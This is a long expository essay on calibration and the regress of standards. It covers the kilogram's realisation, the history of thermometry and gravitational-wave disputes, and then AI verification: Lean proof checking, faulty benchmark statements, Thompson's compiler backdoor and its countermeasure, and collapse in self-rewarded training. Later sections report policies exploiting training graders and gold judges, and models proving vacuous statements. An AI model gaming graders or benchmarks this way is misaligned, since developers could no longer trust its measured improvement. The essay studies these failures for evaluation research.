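N = 8V / a³

atoms. A 1 kg sphere is about 94 mm across and contains roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ of them. The analyst multiplies this number by the mass of one atom, which physicists know in terms of *h*, then corrects for crystal defects and adds the mass of the thin layer of oxide and dirt on the surface.

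Before 2019, scientists used the same experiments to measure *h*, taking the kilogram as known. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) lists the conditions for redefinition that the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM) set in 2013. At least three independent experiments, covering both methods, had to give consistent values of *h* with uncertainties of no more than 5 parts in 100 million. That is 50 µg in a kilogram, about as large as the unexplained drift of the copies.

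By 2017, eight measurements of *h* were precise enough to use, but they were not statistically consistent. The redefinition of the kilogram went ahead, and the disagreement was then about the size of a realised kilogram instead of the value of *h*. The redefinition made *h* exact and gave the mass of the old prototype, which had been exact until then, an uncertainty of 10 µg.

### How the institutes check one another

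National institutes recognise one another's calibration certificates under the 1999 CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement. Each institute must publish the uncertainty it can achieve, run a quality system that others review, and take part in key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same quantity. A public database records how far each result is from a common reference value.

*Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports the third such comparison. Ten institutes each used their own realisation to find the mass of one or two 1 kg standards, then sent the standards to BIPM, which weighed them all against the same platinum-iridium cylinder. For this purpose, BIPM's mass unit had to be "stable, but not accurate", because an error in it would shift every result equally.

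The reference value is the mean of the results, each weighted by 1/*u*², where *u* is its standard uncertainty. It was 10.7 µg below the unit that BIPM still maintains from the old prototype, with an uncertainty of 6.4 µg. The table shows deviations from the reference value.

| Institute | Method | Deviation (µg) | Standard uncertainty (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPM | Kibble balance | −7.0 | 35.5 |
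| LNE, France | Kibble balance | +9.9 | 36.2 |
| METAS, Switzerland | Kibble balance | −40.4 | 53.7 |
| NIST, United States | Kibble balance | −4.3 | 11.8 |
| NRC, Canada | Kibble balance | +20.2 | 9.9 |
| UME, Türkiye | Kibble balance | −25.2 | 36.1 |
| NIM, China | Joule balance, a variant of the Kibble balance | −21.5 | 28.6 |
| NMIJ, Japan | Silicon sphere | −10.7 | 20.0 |
| PTB, Germany | Silicon sphere | −7.8 | 12.1 |
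| CMS/ITRI, Taiwan | Silicon sphere | +14.7 | 37.7 |

To test whether the results were consistent, Stock and colleagues divided each institute's deviation from the reference value by the uncertainty of its result, squared it and added up the squares. The total was 5.5, well below the limit of 16.9. Canada's result, just over two standard uncertainties from the reference value, contributed more than half. Among ten sound results, at least one would be that far off by chance about 40% of the time. But large uncertainties make this test easy to pass. The Swiss result is 40 µg from the reference value but adds only 0.6 to the total because its uncertainty is large.

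The two methods also agree. With the same weights applied to each method separately and the Taiwanese result left out, the balances average about 13 µg above the spheres, with an uncertainty of about 14 µg. This is good evidence against a large error that affects only one method. Agreement among the spheres is weaker evidence, because they share some of their data. The Japanese institute and PTB both used spheres from an earlier international project, and the Taiwanese institute measured only its sphere's surface layer, taking most of the other properties from PTB. The reference value leaves out the Taiwanese result because of Taiwan's membership status at BIPM, not because of the shared data.

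PTB had recently found that its analysis of X-ray spectra overestimated the background and so underestimated the oxygen on its spheres. Correcting this raised its estimate of the surface layers' mass by about 14 µg, and PTB concluded that the same fault had affected its results in the two earlier comparisons. The gap between the German and Canadian results shrank from 50 µg in the previous comparison to 28 µg, and the correction could explain more than half of the change. Comparisons are supposed to help institutes find such faults. But if institutes search harder for faults when they disagree with others than when they agree, their results will converge partly because of when they stop searching.

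Some discrepancies remained unexplained. The Chinese institute sent two standards, and the result for one was 195 µg higher than for the other. Neither the institute nor BIPM could find a clear reason, and they agreed to withdraw the outlier. That standard may have lost mass before its first stability check, but nobody observed this.

### The consensus value

Because the realisations did not agree well enough, the CCM decided that institutes should not yet base their calibrations on their own experiments. They use a consensus value instead, which the committee introduced in 2021 and updates after each key comparison. The latest calculation, CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), gives the last three reference values, relative to the old prototype, as −18.8, −15.2 and −10.7 µg, with a simple average of −14.9 µg.

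The committee did not adopt this average, because a rule allows it to limit any change in the consensus value to 5 µg to keep the world's mass scale steady. The previous value was −7 µg, so the consensus value since 1 March 2026 has been −12 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg. The old prototype therefore now has a mass of 1 kg minus 12 µg. The adopted value differs from the average by 3 µg, which is small compared with the uncertainty, but this difference comes from the committee's choice to keep the scale steady rather than from a measurement.

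The old cylinders no longer define the kilogram, but BIPM still uses them as working standards to link successive comparisons, which take place years apart. Without them, it would be hard to tell whether the realisations had changed between comparisons. BIPM estimates the uncertainty from any drift in its unit between 2019 and 2025 at 5 µg.

### Testing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

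The kilogram had a definition before anyone tried to improve its measurement, but temperature did not. Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, describes the difficulty in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). We cannot observe temperature directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. To do so, we need to know how the height depends on temperature. But to find that out by experiment, we would already need to know the temperature, and we would need a thermometer to measure it.

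This mattered because thermometers disagreed, even when they were all marked at 0° in freezing water and 100° in boiling water, with equal degrees between. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* give Chang's figures, in which a mercury thermometer reads 50° when an alcohol one reads 44° and a water one 26°.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to settle which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He expected the mixture's temperature to be exactly halfway between the two, which was 40° on his scale, where water boiled at 80°. The mercury thermometer read 38.6°, the alcohol one 33.7° and the water one 19.2°, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption in 1808, and testing it would have required a thermometer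 that both men already trusted.

In work published in 1847, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers using almost no theory of heat. He asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, a property he called comparability, because a type that gives two different readings for the same situation cannot be right both times. He compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass with an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of the air inside it.

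| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100° | 100.00° | 100.00° |
| 200° | 201.25° | 199.70° |
| 300° | 305.72° | 301.08° |
| 350° | 360.50° | 354.00° |

The mercury thermometers failed because different kinds of glass expand differently. Air thermometers passed when Regnault filled two to different densities and their readings never differed by more than 0.3° up to about 340°. Not every gas was interchangeable with air, since a thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3° at 320°.

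The test depends on the assumption that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. He thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove it, but that we cannot make sense of a physical property without it.

Thermometers of the same type can agree with each other and still share an error, so passing Regnault's comparability test does not prove them accurate. Regnault did not show that the pressure of air rises evenly with temperature. Two types could also have passed the test while disagreeing with each other, or every type could have failed. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that an experimenter can always think of another condition to vary, so deciding when to stop takes trained judgement.

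### A rough standard that builds a better one

Regnault's use of an air thermometer seemed circular. Some of the air sat in thin connecting tubes outside the heated bulb, and he measured its temperature with a mercury thermometer, the type he had shown to be unreliable. According to NYU's notes, this was acceptable because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers agreed well with air thermometers at the moderate temperatures there.

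Suppose the tubes have 1% of the volume of the bulb and the mercury thermometer is wrong by 2°. Even with the bulb at 340°, that error changes the better instrument's final reading by less than 0.1°. If most of the air had been in the tubes, the error would have carried over with little reduction, and the circularity would have been a serious problem.

Chang calls the larger process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, traces this sequence for temperature. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that liquids expanded when things felt hotter, so they had reason to trust a simple instrument that showed expansion without a numbered scale. That instrument then showed that caves are warmer in summer than in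 winter, although they feel cooler. People trusted it over their own sensations because by then it had agreed with touch in many other cases and was much more consistent.

The next steps were thermometers with numerical scales and then Regnault's comparisons. In the 1840s, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, set out to use the theory of heat engines to define temperature independently of any particular thermometer. He and James Joule used existing thermometers to measure how gases change temperature as they expand. From these measurements they calculated how far an air thermometer departs from the new scale, so existing thermometers helped establish the scale used to correct them.

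Chang considers a later standard better if it improves on criteria such as consistency and precision. He does not claim that this process approaches the truth, because nobody can check a thermometer against the real temperature without relying on another thermometer. Isaac thinks this concedes too much. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured the number of particles in a standard amount of substance from the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid, the charge of the electron, the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. These methods relied on different theories but gave similar numbers. Isaac argues that such close agreement must reflect a stable feature of the world, even if our description of that feature is wrong.

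### The experimenter's regress

Iteration needs a rough standard to start from, and a new kind of detector may have none. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem in *Changing Order* (1985), using the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, which should vibrate when a wave passes. The signals were far stronger than most physicists thought possible. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, and by the mid-1970s few physicists believed him.

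Collins asked how physicists could know that Weber's detector was the faulty one. A good detector gives the right result, which was a signal if strong gravitational waves were reaching the Earth and no signal if they weren't. But to find out whether the waves were there, physicists needed a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. The physicists he interviewed disagreed about which experiments were good and why. He concluded that the evidence alone had not ended the dispute, and that physicists had also relied on reputation, persuasion and judgements of plausibility.

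Calibration seems to offer a way out of the regress. Weber's critics tested their bars with surrogate signals, which stand in for a signal that nobody can produce on demand. They gave the bars small electrical pulses of known size and checked whether the detectors registered them. The critics' method of data analysis detected the pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might have a different shape, which his method would detect better. Collins took this reply seriously, because a calibration only carries over if the instrument responds to the surrogate as it would to a real signal. A medical laboratory makes the same assumption when it treats a reference serum as commutable.

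Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, answered in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that the physicists had good reasons for their verdict besides calibration. The critics had also analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method and still found nothing. Groups had exchanged data, checked one another's analyses and found an error in one of Weber's computer programs. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals in his own records and another group's, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the two sets of records were more than four hours apart.

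The last point is especially strong because it holds whether or not gravitational waves exist. Records made hours apart could not show the same wave arriving at the same moment, so Weber's procedure had produced a positive result where the right answer was known to be negative. This result proves that the procedure could generate false signals, but not that every signal he reported was false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts a similar argument that Franklin and colleagues had made in 1989 about a simpler case that seems circular. An experimenter can test whether objects expand when heated by using a mercury thermometer, even though the thermometer works only because mercury expands. The experimenter first calibrates it against a gas thermometer, which keeps the gas at a constant volume and measures its pressure.

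In *A Strong Confirmation of the Experimenters' Regress* (1994), Collins replied that Franklin had reconstructed the dispute from published papers and adopted the winning side's view of which arguments counted. He argued that Weber could have answered each objection, and that logic did not require anyone to stop listening to him. Collins is right that no single test compelled agreement. But Weber needed a separate excuse for each failure, and physicists could reasonably find all those excuses together less believable than one faulty detector.

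Later detectors had better independent checks. In August 2017, detectors in the United States and Italy recorded gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars, and a space telescope picked up a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the merger. Other telescopes then found the merger's fading light in the same region of the sky. The telescopes and the gravitational-wave detectors work on unrelated principles, so they are very unlikely to all share the same error.

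### Calibration as modelling

Both sides of this dispute treated calibration as a comparison between an instrument and a known signal. The philosopher Eran Tal gives a broader account in several papers, including *Calibration* (2017). In his view, calibrating an instrument means building and testing a model of the whole measuring process. The model explains how a reading, such as a number on a display, depends on the object measured, the instrument and the surroundings. No one can turn the reading into a claim about the object without such a model.

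Atomic clocks show why the model matters. One second is 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from a caesium atom at absolute zero. No laboratory can cool an atom to absolute zero, so every clock needs a calculated correction. Clocks also need a correction for gravity, because a clock on a mountain runs slightly faster than an identical one at sea level. Without a theory of gravity, the people comparing the two clocks would mistake this difference for a fault.

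Timekeepers calculate world time after the fact as a weighted average of many clocks, giving more weight to clocks that have agreed well with earlier averages. According to Isaac, Tal takes the stability of the result as real knowledge, though mainly knowledge about how instruments behave. Isaac suspects that this procedure coordinates clocks rather than measuring anything, since the length of the second is a matter of definition.

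Tal's account also explains how the value assigned to a standard can change when no instrument has changed. When PTB corrected its spectrum model, the mass it assigned to its spheres changed by 14 µg, although the spheres were the same. Laboratories that use the same wrong model will share its error, however good their instruments are.

### What each way of stopping leaves unproved

A definition stops the regress by fixing what a unit means, but it cannot show that any particular weight or apparatus matches the unit, as the ten realisations of the kilogram demonstrate. It also fixes in advance what counts as constant. If silicon atoms slowly became heavier relative to the Planck constant, the new definition would require us to attribute the whole change to the atoms, just as the old one required us to attribute any change to the copies. The new definition is better because physicists have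 strong reasons, independent of the definition, to expect the Planck constant to stay the same.

Agreement between independent methods provides evidence that a definition cannot, but it does not test the assumptions the methods share. All the measurements in Isaac's example assume that matter consists of particles, so their agreement is evidence for the number of particles but not, by itself, for their existence. Agreement can also be persuasive when each method is weak. In the late eighteenth century, Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his pottery kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods. According to NYU, Chang argues that each of these was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

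Iteration is the only one of these approaches available to a new science, because it can begin without a trustworthy standard. It does not prove that another starting point would have led to the same result. An early theory can also shape the measurements that later seem to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the historian Thomas Kuhn. Under Dalton's law, elements combine in simple whole-number proportions, but some of the best measurements of his time contradicted this. Chemists assumed that the law was right and used it to improve their methods. The law turned out to be right, but the same procedure could keep a false law accepted for a long time.

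Someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and Collins's account is most convincing on this point. The CCM will end the use of the consensus value only when the realisations meet a list of criteria, one of which requires at least five experiments to produce consistent results in two consecutive key comparisons. More experiments would better protect against chance agreement, but no measurement can show that five is the right number.

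## Where the regress ends for proof checkers, compilers and AI graders

The chain of standards for mass ends at a definition, backed by comparisons between institutes. AI verifiers need their own anchors, which are results people accept without a further check of the same kind. The strongest anchor is a formal proof, because a program can check every step without any information about the subject.

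### A small program that checks proofs

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that just as the number ρ has the type "real number", a proof that ρ is less than 1 has the type "ρ < 1". Lean's kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, checks a proof by mechanically testing whether the expression has the claimed type.

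People and AI systems rarely write these expressions directly. They use tactics, which are commands that build the expression step by step, and theorems from a large library called Mathlib. Tactics are complicated programs and can have bugs, but the kernel rejects any bad expression they build.

This arrangement meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began one of the earliest proof-checking systems in the 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. The user then has to trust the checker but not whatever found the proof. A language model that fails 99 times out of 100 can still supply a sound proof, because the kernel rejects the failed attempts.

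The kernel could have a bug too. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than Lean's own, which is written in C++. The new checker can check all of Mathlib, though it runs 20% to 50% slower than the C++ one. If a coding error made one kernel accept a false proof, the other would probably reject it. But both implement the same theory, so both would accept a false proof that relied on a contradiction in that theory.

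Carneiro has also begun to prove, in Lean, that the new checker follows the theory. Although the proof relies on Lean itself, an accidental bug would do harm only if it affected that particular proof, and the other kernel can check the proof as well.

Trusting a proof checked in Lean will always require assuming that Lean's logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as powerful as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians trust Lean's axioms because they are close to those of ordinary mathematics, in which long use has revealed no contradiction.

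The user must also trust the software that runs the kernel and reports its result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let the apply? tactic report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem. The bug appeared in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model. Another tactic, native_decide, runs a compiled program and accepts its output, so the user must trust the whole compiler. Bugs in that process have produced proofs of False, from which any statement can be proved. The comparator tool now rejects proofs that use such shortcuts or unapproved axioms.

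### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports the results of automated checks for such faults in 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings, but the number of faulty problems is smaller because the versions overlap, one problem can trigger several checks, and some findings are false alarms. The paper counts 398 findings as mechanically proven. About half of these concern axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model can "prove" it by citing it.

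An earlier version of another benchmark, CombiBench, shows how a statement can be true but not the one intended. The problem involved the shortest period of a repeating sequence, which is the smallest number of places by which the sequence can shift without changing. ABABAB… has a shortest period of 2, because a shift of 1 gives BABABA…. The formal version expressed the idea that N is the shortest period of W with the condition

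for every N′ < N, W does not have period N′.

No sequence can meet this condition, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so every sequence has a "period" of 0. Any theorem about sequences that meet the condition is therefore vacuously true, whatever its conclusion, and a model can prove it without any of the mathematics that the problem was meant to test. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 fixes the condition.

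Other mistakes make a problem impossible. Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so the statement that x/x = 1 for every real number x is false. An author who forgets to exclude 0 has set a problem that no model can solve. The researchers corrected 20 problems with proven faults and gave both versions to two theorem-proving models. Neither model solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores instead. The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out, so a plausible average score is not evidence that a benchmark is sound.

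Finding a mistranslation takes judgement, because it means comparing the formal statement with the original problem. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person still had to review them. With formal proof, the chain of checks therefore still ends with a person, who judges the statement instead of the proof. This is a large gain, since a statement of a few lines can have a proof of thousands.

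Sometimes a suspiciously easy proof reveals the fault. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) uses the same idea as a deliberate test. The conjecture is that a certain family of curved spaces contains only the known examples. The formal proof relied on results from the literature, and a mistake in translating any of them could have introduced a contradiction. To look for one, the researchers had an AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to prove a stronger theorem, which they believed to be out of reach, or to refute one of the borrowed results. Success at either would have strongly suggested a faulty assumption, but failure would be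 weaker evidence that the assumptions were consistent, since it would show only that one agent had found no contradiction in a few hours.

The researchers also replaced borrowed results with formal proofs one at a time, but this did not rule out definitions that no object satisfies. They therefore want to construct the known spaces in Lean to show that the definitions have at least one example.

### A compiler that hides its own fault

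A kernel runs as machine code that a compiler produced from source code. Reading the source does not reveal anything the compiler added. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how an attacker could exploit this in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described a similar attack in a 1974 security evaluation. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) cites both.

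In Thompson's example, an attacker makes two changes to a compiler's source code. The first makes the compiler add a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The second makes it add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker compiles the altered source once and then deletes the changes from it. The compiled compiler still contains both changes and will insert them into every new compiler it builds from the clean source. Inspecting the source of the login program and the compiler would reveal nothing. Inspecting the machine code might reveal the changes, but the tools for doing so are also programs, which the attacker could have altered in the same way.

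*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) uses a second compiler to test a suspect one. Suppose A is the suspect compiler's machine code, S is its source code, and T is a compiler from another supplier. In the simplest case, A's developers produced it by compiling S with A itself. The test has three steps.

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X.
2. Compile S with X to get another compiler, Y.
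3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A contain different machine code because T and A translate programs differently. But if A has not been tampered with, X and A both do what S specifies, so they give the same output for the same input. Compiling S with X produces Y, and compiling S with A reproduces A, so Y and A should be identical. If A contains a hidden attack and T does not, Y will lack the attack and comparing it with A will show a difference.

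A match proves that A corresponds to its source code if several assumptions hold. The same input must always produce the same machine code, S must have the same meaning in both compilers, and the computer that runs the test must not be compromised. T may contain bugs or even attacks, as long as they do not affect these compilations. The test therefore needs much less independence than N-version programming, where programs must fail on different inputs. It requires only that nobody planted the same attack in both compilers, and a tester who doubts this can repeat the test with a third compiler. Wheeler proved the result formally and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small one with a planted attack.

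The test does not show that S is correct, because any bug or back door in the source will appear in both A and Y. Somebody still has to read the source, but they can trust that it matches the program that actually runs.

Language-model graders cannot be tested this way. Their training data does not specify their behaviour the way source code specifies a program's, and two developers who train on the same data will not get identical models. Comparing graders can therefore only show how often they agree.

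### Training without an outside check

Many tasks have neither a formal statement nor an answer key. Some researchers have therefore let the policy produce its own reward, for example by rewarding whichever answers match its most common answer to the question. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what this does. If a share *p* of the policy's answers match the most common one, then fully optimising this reward would change the share to

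*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*), where *k* = exp(1/β)

and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its previous version. Each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by *k*. If *k* is 2 and the share starts at 40%, it rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Real training goes only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. Whether the answer is correct does not enter the formula, so training makes the policy repeat its most common answer more often even when that answer is wrong.

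He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems in this way. At first it did as well as a model trained with the correct answers. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Tuning the settings delayed this collapse, but even with the most stable settings it happened after about 1,000 steps. Other self-generated rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty about each word led to repetition.

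The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only increased the model's confidence in it. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

Training without outside checks does not always fail. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. suggest that a model can overfit a small set without changing its general behaviour much. Scores on competition problems improved even after training on 32 problems for which the most common answer was almost always wrong. The model can hardly have learned correct solutions from being rewarded for those answers, but it may have learned something more general, such as how to present an answer.

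A policy can sometimes check its own work usefully. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. When the same models both solved the puzzles and judged the solutions, accuracy rose well above what a reward for low uncertainty achieved. The judgements became less accurate around step 200 as the policy exploited them, but then recovered. He et al. classify this as an external reward, although the verdicts come from the model being trained. Self-checking worked because verifying a solution is much easier than finding one, but it was fragile. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two sets of checking instructions.

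### How little outside checking is enough

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) add one outside check per problem. The policy writes eight answers, and the most common one becomes the candidate. One language model translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, a second checks the translation, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove it. If Lean accepts a proof, every answer that matches the candidate earns a reward.

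If no proof succeeds, the method uses a fallback that compares the remaining answers with one another. Suppose four of the eight answers are 10, two are 12, one is 7 and one is 9, and nobody can prove that 10 is right. Each 12 then gets about +0.09, the 7 and the 9 get about −0.08 each, and each 10 gets almost nothing. The fallback favours the second most common answer, although nothing has verified that answer either.

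Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Most common answer | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof, with the runner-up fallback | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
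| Proof, with no reward if unproven | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, with the most common answer rewarded if unproven | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

With the fallback, the proof check matched the answer key for all three models. Chen and colleagues read the last row as evidence that rewarding an unproven majority speeds up collapse. But their formula for that method rewards the most common answer whether or not a proof succeeds, as the third row does. The two rows should be about equal, yet they differ by more than seven points for the largest model. Either the implementations differed or results vary greatly from run to run. If results vary that much, the close match with the answer key could be partly luck.

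The method also uses more outside checking than "one check per problem" may suggest. Each training step covers 128 problems, and early in training the checks add about 200 seconds to a step that would otherwise take 100. Storing verdicts reduces this added time later in training, when the policy often repeats answers that Lean has already checked.

Although Lean accepts only valid proofs, 15.5% of the answers that passed the whole procedure were wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the translation, which makes them another example of the specification gap. When a language model acted as judge, 24.1% of the answers it accepted were wrong, but it rejected only 3.9% of correct answers, compared with 12.0% for the proof procedure.

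Another option is to obtain correct answers for some of the problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) select a small set of problems for labelling and use the policy's own answers as labels for the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that labelling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose which ones to label, but not when they were chosen at random.

The choice of which problems to label affects how many errors remain. Suppose the most common answer is wrong for 300 of 1,000 problems and the developer can buy 200 labels. Labeling problems at random would correct about 60 errors and leave 240, while labeling only problems with wrong answers would correct 200 and leave 100. A real method has to predict which answers are wrong before they are labeled, so its benefit will lie somewhere in between.

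Even a poor outside check can help if training does not rely on it completely. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a verifier whose acceptances were correct only 25% to 39% of the time. In the study, giving accepted answers more weight in the vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every rejected answer made results worse.

### When the standard grader is misled too

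Essays and advice can rarely be checked against a proof or an answer key. Developers often use one grader to supply the reward and a stronger one, called the gold judge, to check whether the policy has really improved.

That measurement failed in the experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026), where policies trained against graders that reason step by step also earned undeserved high scores from the gold judge. Gupta and Joshi report that graders without such reasoning were no safer, since policies exploited them at every size. One policy trained against a reasoning grader reached a win rate of 89.6% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, but that benchmark also uses a language model as its judge, so the score is weak evidence of good writing.

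The better training grader therefore made the problem harder to see. If a policy exploits a weakness that only the training grader has, the gold judge's lower scores give a warning, but if both graders have the weakness, their scores rise together, as they would if the policy had improved. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit the gold judge even when the judge is kept out of training, though not how often this happens with other graders and tasks. An even stronger language model could have the same weakness. A person who reads a sample of the outputs, or a program that checks a specific requirement, would be less likely to share it.

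### Criteria that change during grading

The standards people grade by can also change. *Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 paper by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, examined how practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps them write criteria for judging a language model's outputs and align automated graders with their own verdicts. The paper reported that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading outputs changes their criteria, an effect it called criteria drift. The qualitative part of the study involved only nine practitioners, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is.

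Suppose a reviewer of customer-service replies starts by requiring an apology in every reply. After 50 replies, she notices that apologies sound odd when nothing has gone wrong, so she now requires one only if the customer has complained. The new rule is better, and she could hardly have foreseen every such case, but her first 50 labels still follow the old rule. If regrading those replies would change 12 of her 100 labels, a grader's measured agreement with her could shift by up to 12 percentage points even though the grader had not changed.

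Revisions like this can improve the standard, much as early thermometers helped people build better ones, but only if people also use the new standard to correct the old results. The reviewer has to write down the revised rule, apply it to the old outputs and measure the grader again. Revisions should also become rarer with each batch, and other people should reach similar verdicts when they apply the new rule. If every batch brings another change, or if she revises the rule whenever a favourite model does badly, the grader's measured error rates mean very little. A developer can guard against the second problem by hiding which model wrote each output and fixing the criteria before the final comparison.

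### What each anchor secures

| Anchor | What it secures | What it assumes | Tasks it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | The correct verdict on each constructed case | The rule for building cases is right, and real outputs resemble the cases | Short answers, code and structured data; prose only with human review |
| Proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Consistent axioms, a sound checker, honest software and a faithful translation | Mathematics and programs with a formal specification |
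| Independent agreement | Protection against errors that affect only one method | The methods do not share the error | Any task with two or more different methods |
| Human verdict | The output meets the criteria as these judges apply them | The judges understand the output, and the criteria are stable | Almost any task, but only for small samples |

Each anchor depends on others. A person has to read the formal statement before a proof can count as an answer to the original problem. Constructed cases reveal a verifier's errors only for the changes somebody thought to make. People can judge the widest range of tasks, but they are less reliable when an output is too long or technical for them to follow.

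One response is that the regress is harmless because no check needs to be beyond doubt. If several fallible checks work in different ways and reach the same verdict, they can be wrong only by coincidence. In Wheeler's test, for example, a match is convincing even if neither compiler is fully trusted.

The opposing view is that checks often share blind spots, which agreement between them cannot reveal. Separately written programs had this problem, and a panel of nine language-model graders can be only about as informative as two independent graders. Training makes the problem worse because a policy can learn to produce outputs that every check wrongly accepts.

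Both views accept that agreement is good evidence when errors are independent, but they differ over how often anyone can know that the errors are independent. For two compilers from unconnected suppliers, the assumption of independence is narrow, and a tester can argue for it from their history. For language-model graders, the measured correlations are evidence against it. A developer can look for shared weaknesses by running all the checks on the same constructed cases and counting how often they fail together.

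Agreement between checks is therefore most convincing when the checks differ in kind, such as a proof and a human reader, and the outputs were not optimised against any of them. It is least convincing when several language models approve the work of a policy that was trained against one of them, even if the others were not used in the training.
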